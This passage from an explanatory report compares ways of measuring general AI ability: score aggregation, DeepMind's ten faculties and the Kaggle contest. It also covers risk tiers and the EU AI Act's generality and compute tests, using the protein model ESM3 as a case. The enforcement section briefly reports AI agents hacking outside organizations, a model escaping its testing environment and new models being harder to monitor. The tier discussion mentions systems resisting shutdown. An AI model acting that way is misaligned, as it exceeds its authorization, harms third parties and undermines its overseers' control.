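Here s₁ to s_n are the domain scores, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the minimum score. For two scores of 90 and 10, these four rules give 50, 30, 18 and 10. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. A system with equal scores in every domain, like Anna, gets the same result at every p, while an uneven system's result drops as p falls.

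On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than the current figure.) The measure still distinguishes the two models but penalizes both for unevenness.

The result depends on how Fourati treats zeros, though. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With the current domain scores, the same floor gives 15%, while a floor of a thousandth gives 31%. No practical memory test could distinguish a millionth of full marks from a thousandth, yet the choice doubles the score. The floor matters much less for the area measure, but a zero in any domain still removes nearly everything that the negative values of p could contribute. A model with one complete gap can therefore score little more than half its ordinary average, however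 well it does in the other domains.

In support of the measure, Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, since percentages on two unrelated tests need not match. Results on the puzzles have also risen quickly. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the ARC Prize contest scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. A program that is good at such puzzles may still lack a balanced set of abilities.

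Each of these totals also depends on how the list divides up the mind. Three of the ten domains concern memory. Merging them into one and weighting the eight remaining domains equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 65%. Stricter rules are even more sensitive to the division, because the more finely a tester divides the abilities, the more likely any system is to score zero on one of them. When Fourati used a weighted geometric mean to recalculate the domain scores from the narrower abilities inside them, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% because it had scored zero on adaptation. Seven of GPT-5's ten domains contain at least one zero.

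Which rule is right depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness in the work at hand. Fourati argues that it usually can't, because human abilities depend on one another and a complex machine is only as good as its worst part. But a model with no long-term memory can still proofread an essay well. It would struggle to manage a client's affairs for a year unless it kept good notes, and if notes are enough, its zero for memory matters much less than the geometric mean implies. Genewein and colleagues' account of what AI could do by 2026 suggests that workarounds work better than Hendrycks and colleagues expected, but it doesn't show whether they are enough for work that lasts months.

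### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues wrote partly in response to earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which they think cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list draws more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which combine several of the others.

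| Faculty | What it covers | Closest match in *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual and auditory processing |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | Parts of writing, vision and hearing |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | None of its own |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Long-term memory storage |
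| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | General knowledge and the memory domains |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | None of its own |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach | Planning and adaptation |
| Problem solving (composite) | Solving problems in a particular field | Mathematics, in part |
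| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding people and responding well | Spread over several domains |

The two lists differ most clearly on speed. Speed makes up a tenth of the total score in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it separately for each faculty. They also keep a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, separate from the ten faculties.

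They propose testing a system in three stages. First, testers give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability at a time, vary in format and range from easy to very hard for people. The developer should never have seen them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (American high school). Finally, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

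Burnell and colleagues give three examples of such profiles:

- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

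The systems in these examples are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues did not test any real model, so they report no score comparable to GPT-5's 57%.

The three examples use no total score, but all of them sort systems by their weakest faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 45th on the last would belong with the first example, as would one at the 10th percentile on everything. This is the minimum rule, with percentiles in place of points. *Levels of AGI* left open what share of the abilities a system must pass, whereas this rule requires all of them. The two systems would get the same label, so readers would need the full profiles to see how they differ.

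Burnell and colleagues describe the second example as a system that can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but it may be a different half each time. Only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten faculties if the faculties were unrelated, rising to one in two if people's rankings were the same on every faculty. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real figure lies between these. A system with the second profile would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with.

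The 99th percentile is also hard to measure, because in a sample of 100 people one person's score determines it. Burnell and colleagues want testers to report the uncertainty in every estimate, including uncertainty that arises because a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Which people to compare with

*Levels of AGI* compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Most people in Burnell and colleagues' sample would have no training in a given specialty, so the same system can rank much higher against them. Suppose that one in ten adults in that sample can program, and that a system writes better code than 40% of those who can. Among skilled adults it is at the 40th percentile, too low for the grid's Competent level. In the broader sample it outperforms the 90% who can't program and 4% who can, which puts it at the 94th percentile, high enough for the grid's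 Expert level.

The difference would be smaller for abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as attention, and larger for problem solving in technical fields. The skilled group suits questions about jobs, while the broader one is needed to judge whether a machine has the ordinary range of human abilities. A claim that AI has passed "the median human" therefore means little until the speaker specifies which humans. *A Definition of AGI* instead uses a well-educated adult, which is a fixed standard and not a percentile. A model that had reached this standard would get the same score whether it was slightly or far better than such a person.

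Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues also differ on what counts as part of an AI system. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the system as a whole. A chatbot that kept notes on past conversations might then earn a good score for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to regard the notes as a contortion that hides a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They suggest deciding about tools case by case and giving the human sample the same ones.

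The choice can change results considerably. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026), Nicholas Kang, who manages benchmarks at Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, describes an AI company that objected to its model's score on a Kaggle test, ran the test again and published a much better score. According to Kang, the company had used a feature of its own software that shortens the record of a long task, and Kaggle had not switched that feature on for any model. Two testers using the same list of faculties could disagree in the same way about memory.

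### What the Kaggle contest produced

Burnell and colleagues found good tests for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but many of these tests were public, so models may have trained on the answers. Other faculties had few usable tests. On March 17, 2026, DeepMind and Kaggle therefore opened a contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

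One winner in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple games in which the rules or goals change partway through. In the farm games, a player chooses each turn between gathering resources by hand and building a farm that will gather them later. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of Turn Bench's designers, describes one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models that had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake and then kept building. In the battle games, which resemble a simplified Pokémon fight, another model found a winning match-up on its third turn but spent many more turns rechecking the alternatives. The five people who tried the battle games found them trivial.

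That is clearly the kind of task Burnell and colleagues asked for, one that is easy for people and hard for some models. But five testers are not a representative sample, and the designer acknowledges that the games do not closely resemble real work and that results vary with the prompt.

Another entry in the same track asked models to schedule employees' shifts. Software can calculate the best possible schedule, so the test gives partial credit from 0 to 100. The problems grow from 105 slots to 3,360. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) gives these results for the four models with the highest averages:

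| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

The average hides a difference even within one narrow task. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks last of the four models overall but second on the largest problems, because its score falls more slowly as the problems grow. A low score on the large problems isn't clear evidence of poor planning, since the extra slots may add more work than planning difficulty, as extra disks do in the Towers of Hanoi. The scale also scores models against a perfect schedule rather than against people, so the same problems would have to be given to a sample of adults before these results could go in a cognitive profile.

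Some work from the contest went into a larger project, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which contains 452 items on the contest's five faculties and extra questions that check how well a model monitors its own answers. A sixth task, added during the contest, tests whether a model adjusts its behavior when the payoffs for right and wrong answers change. Its designers caution that the battery covers only part of metacognition.

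*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports that users of the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-written. The piece doesn't examine that entry, which might contain a sound test even if AI wrote the description. While the contest was running, Kang and Aaron said that judging originality still required human experts, and that getting the experts to agree took work.

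DeepMind has since worked on two of the other requirements. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a trial of tests that hide the questions from the model's developer and the model's internal details from the tester. If the method works at scale, an outside body could test a private model on questions new to the model, which is close to what Burnell and colleagues asked for.

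The other project concerns reliability. In November, Kelly (2026) introduced a set of 544 prompts in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The prompts are simple everyday questions, and the exam checks whether a model answers them correctly every time it is asked (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The best model, which was not one of Google's, scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). A test that asks each question only once can't distinguish a model that always answers correctly from one that usually does.

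These projects supply parts of the method, but none has produced a ten-faculty profile of a real model measured against a representative sample of adults.

### Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

Psychologists use short, artificial tasks because performance on them correlates with performance on other tasks. A person who can repeat a long string of digits will probably also be good at following complicated spoken instructions, since both depend on working memory. A tape recorder can repeat any string of digits but can't follow instructions. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities correlate in people. Machines develop differently, so a test that measures working memory well in humans could measure it poorly in a language model.

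In *A Definition of AGI*, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get full marks for working memory for text, although GPT-5 is much better at handling long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this improvement appears under reading comprehension instead. Working memory tasks such as remembering a short list suit the limits of human memory, and they were too easy to separate the two models.

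Hendrycks and colleagues respond to several versions of this objection. If a company has trained its model on the test questions, graders can rephrase them or use similar ones. If a model has learned to pass one data set without having the underlying ability, graders can switch to better tests, because the definition lists tasks, not data sets. They also chose narrow abilities to make it harder for a system's strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. These answers deal well with cheating and badly made tests, but they don't show that the ten domains are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities, because the evidence for that division is about people.

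Burnell and colleagues concede more, saying that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines and that machines will probably have abilities with no human equivalent. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so they had to add a form of perception that people don't have. They define each faculty by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how, and ask for tasks in many formats so that a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on all. They also list the risk that a test measures the wrong thing as one of the main sources of uncertainty in a profile.

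A designer of Turn Bench won a prize under this framework but remained doubtful. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* argues that human and machine intelligence are roughly comparable in behavior but not in their internal workings. The designer also worries that scores may not reflect the best a model can do, since small changes in a prompt can alter them. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking test results to success at work, but the designer points out that little such evidence exists for language models.

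Defining the faculties by results answers part of the objection. If a test is only meant to show whether a system can do the tasks in it, how the system does them doesn't matter. The objection still applies when someone uses the score to predict performance on other tasks, which is the main reason for testing ten faculties instead of every job in the economy. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Zhou and colleagues made a similar check for their 18 scales when they used the demands of test items to predict success on benchmarks outside the training data. A comparable study of the ten faculties would test whether a model's score for executive functions predicts how often it finishes a long project, and does so better than its average over all ten.

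## Risk tiers and laws that use generality and capability

Safety researchers and lawmakers have begun to use generality and performance to decide how much caution an AI system calls for. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, treat the two as separate influences on risk and add a third, which they call control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would base requirements on how many of three properties are strong. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, bases developers' obligations on separate tests of generality and capability. A narrow system that is very good at something hazardous, such as designing biological molecules, is a hard case for all three approaches.

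### Generality, capability and control

Warnings about superintelligence often assume that danger rises with a system's level of intelligence, without specifying what that level measures. Burden and Hernández-Orallo replace it with capability, generality and control. Capability is the area under the agent characteristic curve, and generality is how steeply the curve falls. Control is how reliable and deliberate the agent's behavior is, not how much control people have over the agent.

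Higher capability can make a system safer at first, since an incompetent one fails at its job. But as capability grows, people find it harder to foresee the system's actions and their side effects. Once a system is better than people in some field, they can't fully predict what it will do there, because anyone who could would be equally good.

Generality can raise or lower risk. A system that does many kinds of task takes longer to check, but a highly general system fails on predictable tasks. Easy-first and Half-everywhere, two of the hypothetical agents described earlier, both have a capability of 5. Easy-first would never fail on tasks up to difficulty 5, while Half-everywhere would fail on half of them. Above difficulty 5, Easy-first does worse because it always fails. Burden and Hernández-Orallo warn that hard tasks may also be more dangerous.

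Generality has two meanings in these arguments. Breadth across subjects makes a system more work to check, while measured generality, the steepness of the curve, makes its failures predictable. A system could have either without the other, so a regulator who wanted predictable failures would have to look at the curve rather than at how many things the system can do.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect more control to reduce risk if the agent's goals are safe, because a deliberate agent is easier to predict. But an agent that also has a lot of control over its surroundings may leave other agents less freedom. The factors can also affect one another. For example, a capable and general system might exploit a weakness in its environment to gain new ways to act.

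### Pits on a grid

Burden and Hernández-Orallo make the three factors exact in a simple world, a rectangular grid where an agent moves one cell at a time and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some cells are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there for the rest of the attempt. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit, averaged over many grids. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal, so a grid that the random agent solves 30% of the time has difficulty 0.7.

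An agent's control on one grid is

c(π, μ) = H_max − H(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is the grid. H(μ, π) is the entropy of the states the agent is expected to visit, which measures how widely its visits are spread, and H_max is the largest possible entropy. On a grid of 16 cells, an agent that spends equal time in every cell has an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum, so its control is 0. An agent that spends equal time in only four cells on the way to the goal has an entropy of 2 bits and a control of 2.

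A direct route through eight cells would give a control of only 1, so greater distance lowers the score even when the agent is equally deliberate. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that testers may need to adjust control for difficulty, because the maximum entropy also rises as problems get harder.

The agent's overall control is its average control over the grids on which it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability the tester chooses. Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that raising this average lowers risk. They reason that an agent with low entropy rarely strays from its successful path, so it has fewer chances to enter a pit.

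That reasoning covers only the grids that the agent nearly always solves. An agent that falls into a pit can't reach the goal, so if δ is 5%, its risk on those grids is at most 5% regardless of its control. Most of its risk may come from the other grids, which the average leaves out. An agent that always walked east would succeed whenever the goal lay due east along a clear path. Its control would be high because its visits would cover few cells, but on other grids it would walk into any pit in its way.

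*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* is a position paper that argues from definitions. Burden and Hernández-Orallo report no experiment in the grid world and leave for later work the question of how closely the three factors are related. They give good reasons to measure the factors separately, but no evidence of how much each contributes to risk.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute, which helped fund that paper, published its own scheme in February 2025, reinterpreting the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Intelligence" means competence at tasks, which is the same as performance in DeepMind's grid. Morris and colleagues put autonomy in a separate table, but the institute counts it alongside the other two.

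| Property | A system is strong in it if | Examples | Systems that are not strong in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do tasks of many steps or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | Self-driving cars, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
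| Intelligence | It matches human experts at its best tasks or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

(MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games without being told the rules.)

The number of strong properties a system has determines its risk tier, from 0 to 3. Tier 4 depends only on computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

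| Tier | Trigger | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | None | None |
| 1 | One | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | Approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorized level |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan in advance | Certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
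| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The institute models Tier 2 on nuclear power, where American regulators approve a plant only if a study puts the risk of a meltdown below one in a million per year. Tier 3 requires much more, including a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes, and hopes that AI will learn to write verifiable software that does the same work. Until then, Tier 3 would effectively ban AGI made from neural networks.

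The two compute caps are fairly close in scale, since a system running at 10^20 FLOP per second would take about 116 days to perform the 10^27 operations allowed for training. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the caps would stop AI from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. He thinks governments could enforce the caps through security features in AI chips, because only a handful of companies make the chips.

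Aguirre focuses on the three properties together because a machine that combined them, as humans do, could replace people outright, while one that lacked any of them would still need people. Aguirre's bar is higher than the institute's, since each property must match or exceed top human capability. Developers of systems that combined all three would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from this rule. Aguirre treats the combination as a single condition, so a system with only two strong properties counts as limited, whereas the institute's tiers add a requirement for each property.

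### What the count treats as equal

The institute places AlphaFold and GPT-3 in Tier 1 and o3 in Tier 2. Its examples of strong and weak properties also imply tiers for other systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-3 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 (implied) |
| MuZero | Not rated | Strong | Strong | At least 2 (implied) |
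| o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |

AlphaFold is better than any human at one task, while GPT-3 attempted almost anything with words and did much of it badly. They are opposites in generality and performance, which this kind of scheme is supposed to separate, yet they get the same tier and the same requirements. Counting the three properties combines them into a single scale, much as averaging gave Anna and Ben the same result.

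The count also does not depend on what a system is good at. A program that could only identify birdsong, but did so as well as experts, would join AlphaFold in Tier 1. MuZero, which plays games, would face stricter rules than AlphaFold, even though skill at Atari games poses no danger. A strong property adds one to the count whether the system equals human experts or far surpasses them.

These rankings make more sense if the danger is that people lose control of a machine. AlphaFold can't act on its own and GPT-3 couldn't carry out a difficult plan, so both were unlikely to escape human control, and a low tier for each is reasonable. A low tier is less reasonable if the danger is misuse, because a person who wants to do harm can supply the autonomy and needs only the system's skill.

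Under the thresholds, a general model has to match experts across "a broad range of tasks", but the standards, like DeepMind's grid, don't list the tasks or set the share of them required. Autonomy has changed quickly, and the security work that Genewein and colleagues reported AI doing on its own fits the institute's description of strong autonomy. The best general models of 2026 would therefore probably be in Tier 3, which requires a proof that nobody knows how to supply.

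### The AI Act's two tests

The AI Act uses generality and capability as separate conditions. Its rules for "general-purpose AI models" apply to providers, the companies or other bodies that develop such models and put them on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The word "competently" adds a performance requirement to the test of generality, but the Act does not specify the level required.

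The second test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model that has them as one "with systemic risk". The Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

| | Less capable than the most advanced models | High-impact capabilities |
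|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | No duties under these rules | No duties under these rules |
| General-purpose | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | The same, plus model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity |

(Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation. Other parts of the Act regulate AI according to its use.)

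Under the Act's definition, only a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities can pose a systemic risk. A narrow model therefore can't pose a systemic risk, however much harm it could do. The top right cell of the table contains no duties because lawmakers made generality the first condition.

The capability test is also relative, because the Commission expects the required level to change as models improve. This keeps the rules focused on the most advanced models, but an older model that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous after better ones appeared.

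### Training compute as a substitute for both tests

The Act contains no method for measuring significant generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a precise list of tasks is not feasible because models have too many capabilities and uses. The Commission instead presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A provider can check both facts easily.

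The compute figure comes from a passage in the Act's introduction that associates significant generality with models of at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission added the language condition because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

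The Act itself sets the threshold for high-impact capabilities at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. A provider that expects to cross this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, so notice may be due before training is complete. The provider can try to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. But it can't avoid the duties by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe. The threshold was still in force in the version of the Act dated July 27, 2026.

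The guidelines include several examples of models that used a lot of compute but have narrow abilities.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the compute and output criterion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Trained on text, narrow abilities | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
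| Generates songs from lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |

The transcription and music models show that the Commission does not treat compute as the same thing as generality. Conversely, a model that fails the criterion still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has significant generality and does a wide range of tasks competently.

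For an ordinary language model, however, the amount of training compute decides both tests. Below 10^23 FLOP the model presumably has neither property, between 10^23 and 10^25 it is general, and above 10^25 it is general and highly capable. The law defines generality and capability separately, but in routine cases it uses a single compute scale for both, with a filter for the type of output. A language model could be classified as narrow with high-impact capabilities only if someone examined what it could do.

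The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other measures. In *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lawmakers wrote that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute can't predict these separately. If a developer used 10^24 FLOP to train a language model and the same amount to train a weather model, the two would differ greatly in breadth, but only the output filter would distinguish them.

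When the Commission designates a model below the 10^25 threshold, it can consider more evidence. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the relevant annex, lists criteria that include a model's parameters, data, compute, types of input and output, the number of tasks it can do without extra training, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The list resembles an ability profile more than a ladder, although it has no scores or weights. It applies only to models that have already passed the test of generality.

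### A protein model outside the rules

ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, is an example of a specialized model in a hazardous field. Users supply some information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through its own service, which filters requests for safety.

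Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier and conclude that its provider should have the systemic-risk duties. Their evidence of danger is limited, because they relied on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and they acknowledge that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. They also cite Peppin and others, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. But the legal question does not depend on ESM3 being dangerous today, because a much better successor would raise it again.

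The main obstacle to classifying ESM3 as general-purpose is that it generates proteins, while "language" in the guidelines appears to mean human language, since they mention text and speech. ESM3 also resembles one of the guidelines' examples of excluded models, a model of physical systems. If ESM3 is not general-purpose, the systemic-risk duties don't apply to it. The same would be true of AlphaFold and other biological models.

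The Act is less clear than the guidelines. ESM3 can predict structures, suggest functions, generate sequences and improve existing designs. These could be "a wide range of distinct tasks", or they could all be part of one narrow activity, protein design. A similar choice arose in tests of AGI, where splitting or merging mental abilities changed how general a model looked. The billion-parameter passage supports including ESM3, but the Act's typical examples are models that generate text, audio, images or video, which suggests excluding it.

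Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, and that another passage mentions lower barriers to developing weapons, so lawmakers did consider biology. But because the annex applies only to general-purpose models, a model specialized in biological sequences may never be assessed under it.

Qureshi and colleagues seem to give the wrong training compute for the smallest ESM3. They write that it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the guidelines' threshold, to train on 771 billion tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through that data. It would need about 165 passes to reach the stated total, whereas the largest version would need two or three, so the figure probably belongs to the largest version. If so,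 the gap is wider than they suggest, because the smallest version, which anyone can run without the company's filters, falls below the compute threshold and also doesn't meet the language requirement.

Qureshi and colleagues offer four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly, classify ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as a systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines to drop the language condition, or add a test for models that do many different tasks within one field.
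- Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses.

They prefer the first two together because the Commission could act without new legislation. That would bring in ESM3, but only by stretching "generality" to cover a model that works only with proteins. Amending Article 51 would take longer, but it would let the Commission consider danger directly. It would also cover a model that did a single hazardous task extremely well, which no plausible reading of "general-purpose" could include.

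### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test a model, order measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice and formal powers as a fallback. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

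Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. On August 24 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The capability test therefore already affects how closely the office examines a company.

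The first serious case concerns what AI agents did. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

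Both sides of that dispute have some basis. Article 3 excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An unreleased model under test could fit this exclusion, however general and capable it is. But under the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and providers of systemic-risk models should keep assessing risks from that point on. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

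In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterward. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined a provider or recalled a model under these rules.

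Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask for full enforcement. They object that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Because compute is used as a proxy for both generality and capability, a provider that underestimated it could keep a model out of the stricter class without anyone testing the model.

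### A narrow system in a hazardous field

The three schemes would differ widely in how they treat a narrow specialist, such as a future model that designs proteins better than any human scientist, can do nothing else, and acts only when a user asks it to.

| Scheme | Likely classification | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Burden and Hernández-Orallo | High capability on protein tasks; generality and control depend on test results | Nothing automatic, since the scheme is for analysis |
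| Future of Life Institute | Tier 1, because only intelligence is strong | No conditions on training; safety audits for deployment |
| Aguirre's liability rule | Not a combination of all three properties | Protection from strict liability |
| EU AI Act | Probably not general-purpose | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission makes an exception |

Burden and Hernández-Orallo's three measures could even make the model look safe. If it solved every design problem up to a high level of difficulty and behaved consistently, it would score well on all three. In their grid world, such scores would mean few accidents. Falling into a pit there harms the agent's own task, but a user who wants a dangerous protein gets it when the model succeeds, so the same reliability would make the model more useful to that user. A tester would have to define a second kind of risk, the probability that the model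 completes a harmful request, which might rise with the same three scores.

The institute's scheme would require an audit, in which testers could discover the problem by trying to obtain dangerous designs. A national authority could then act on it. But the developer would not have to register the model before training or show that the risk was below an authorized level, both of which the scheme would require for MuZero. The AI Act, as the Commission now interprets it, would not require even an audit. Aguirre's liability rule would give the developer a reason to prefer such a model, because Aguirre regards narrow tools as safer.

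The answer could change if someone connected the protein model to a general AI agent. The agent could plan the work, use the protein model to generate designs and explain the results to a user with little training. The institute would probably put the combined system in Tier 3. In the EU, the protein model would stay outside the general-purpose rules, but the Commission could designate the agent's underlying model as posing systemic risk, partly because of the tools it can use. Both results depend on regulators knowing about the connection, and someone who had downloaded the protein model could connect it to an agent without their knowledge.

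A rule based on the field of use would not depend on that connection. AI companies already set their own danger thresholds this way, with separate limits for fields such as biology. The amendment to Article 51 that Qureshi and colleagues describe would move EU law in the same direction, because a model skilled with biological sequences could then trigger duties even if it had no other skills.

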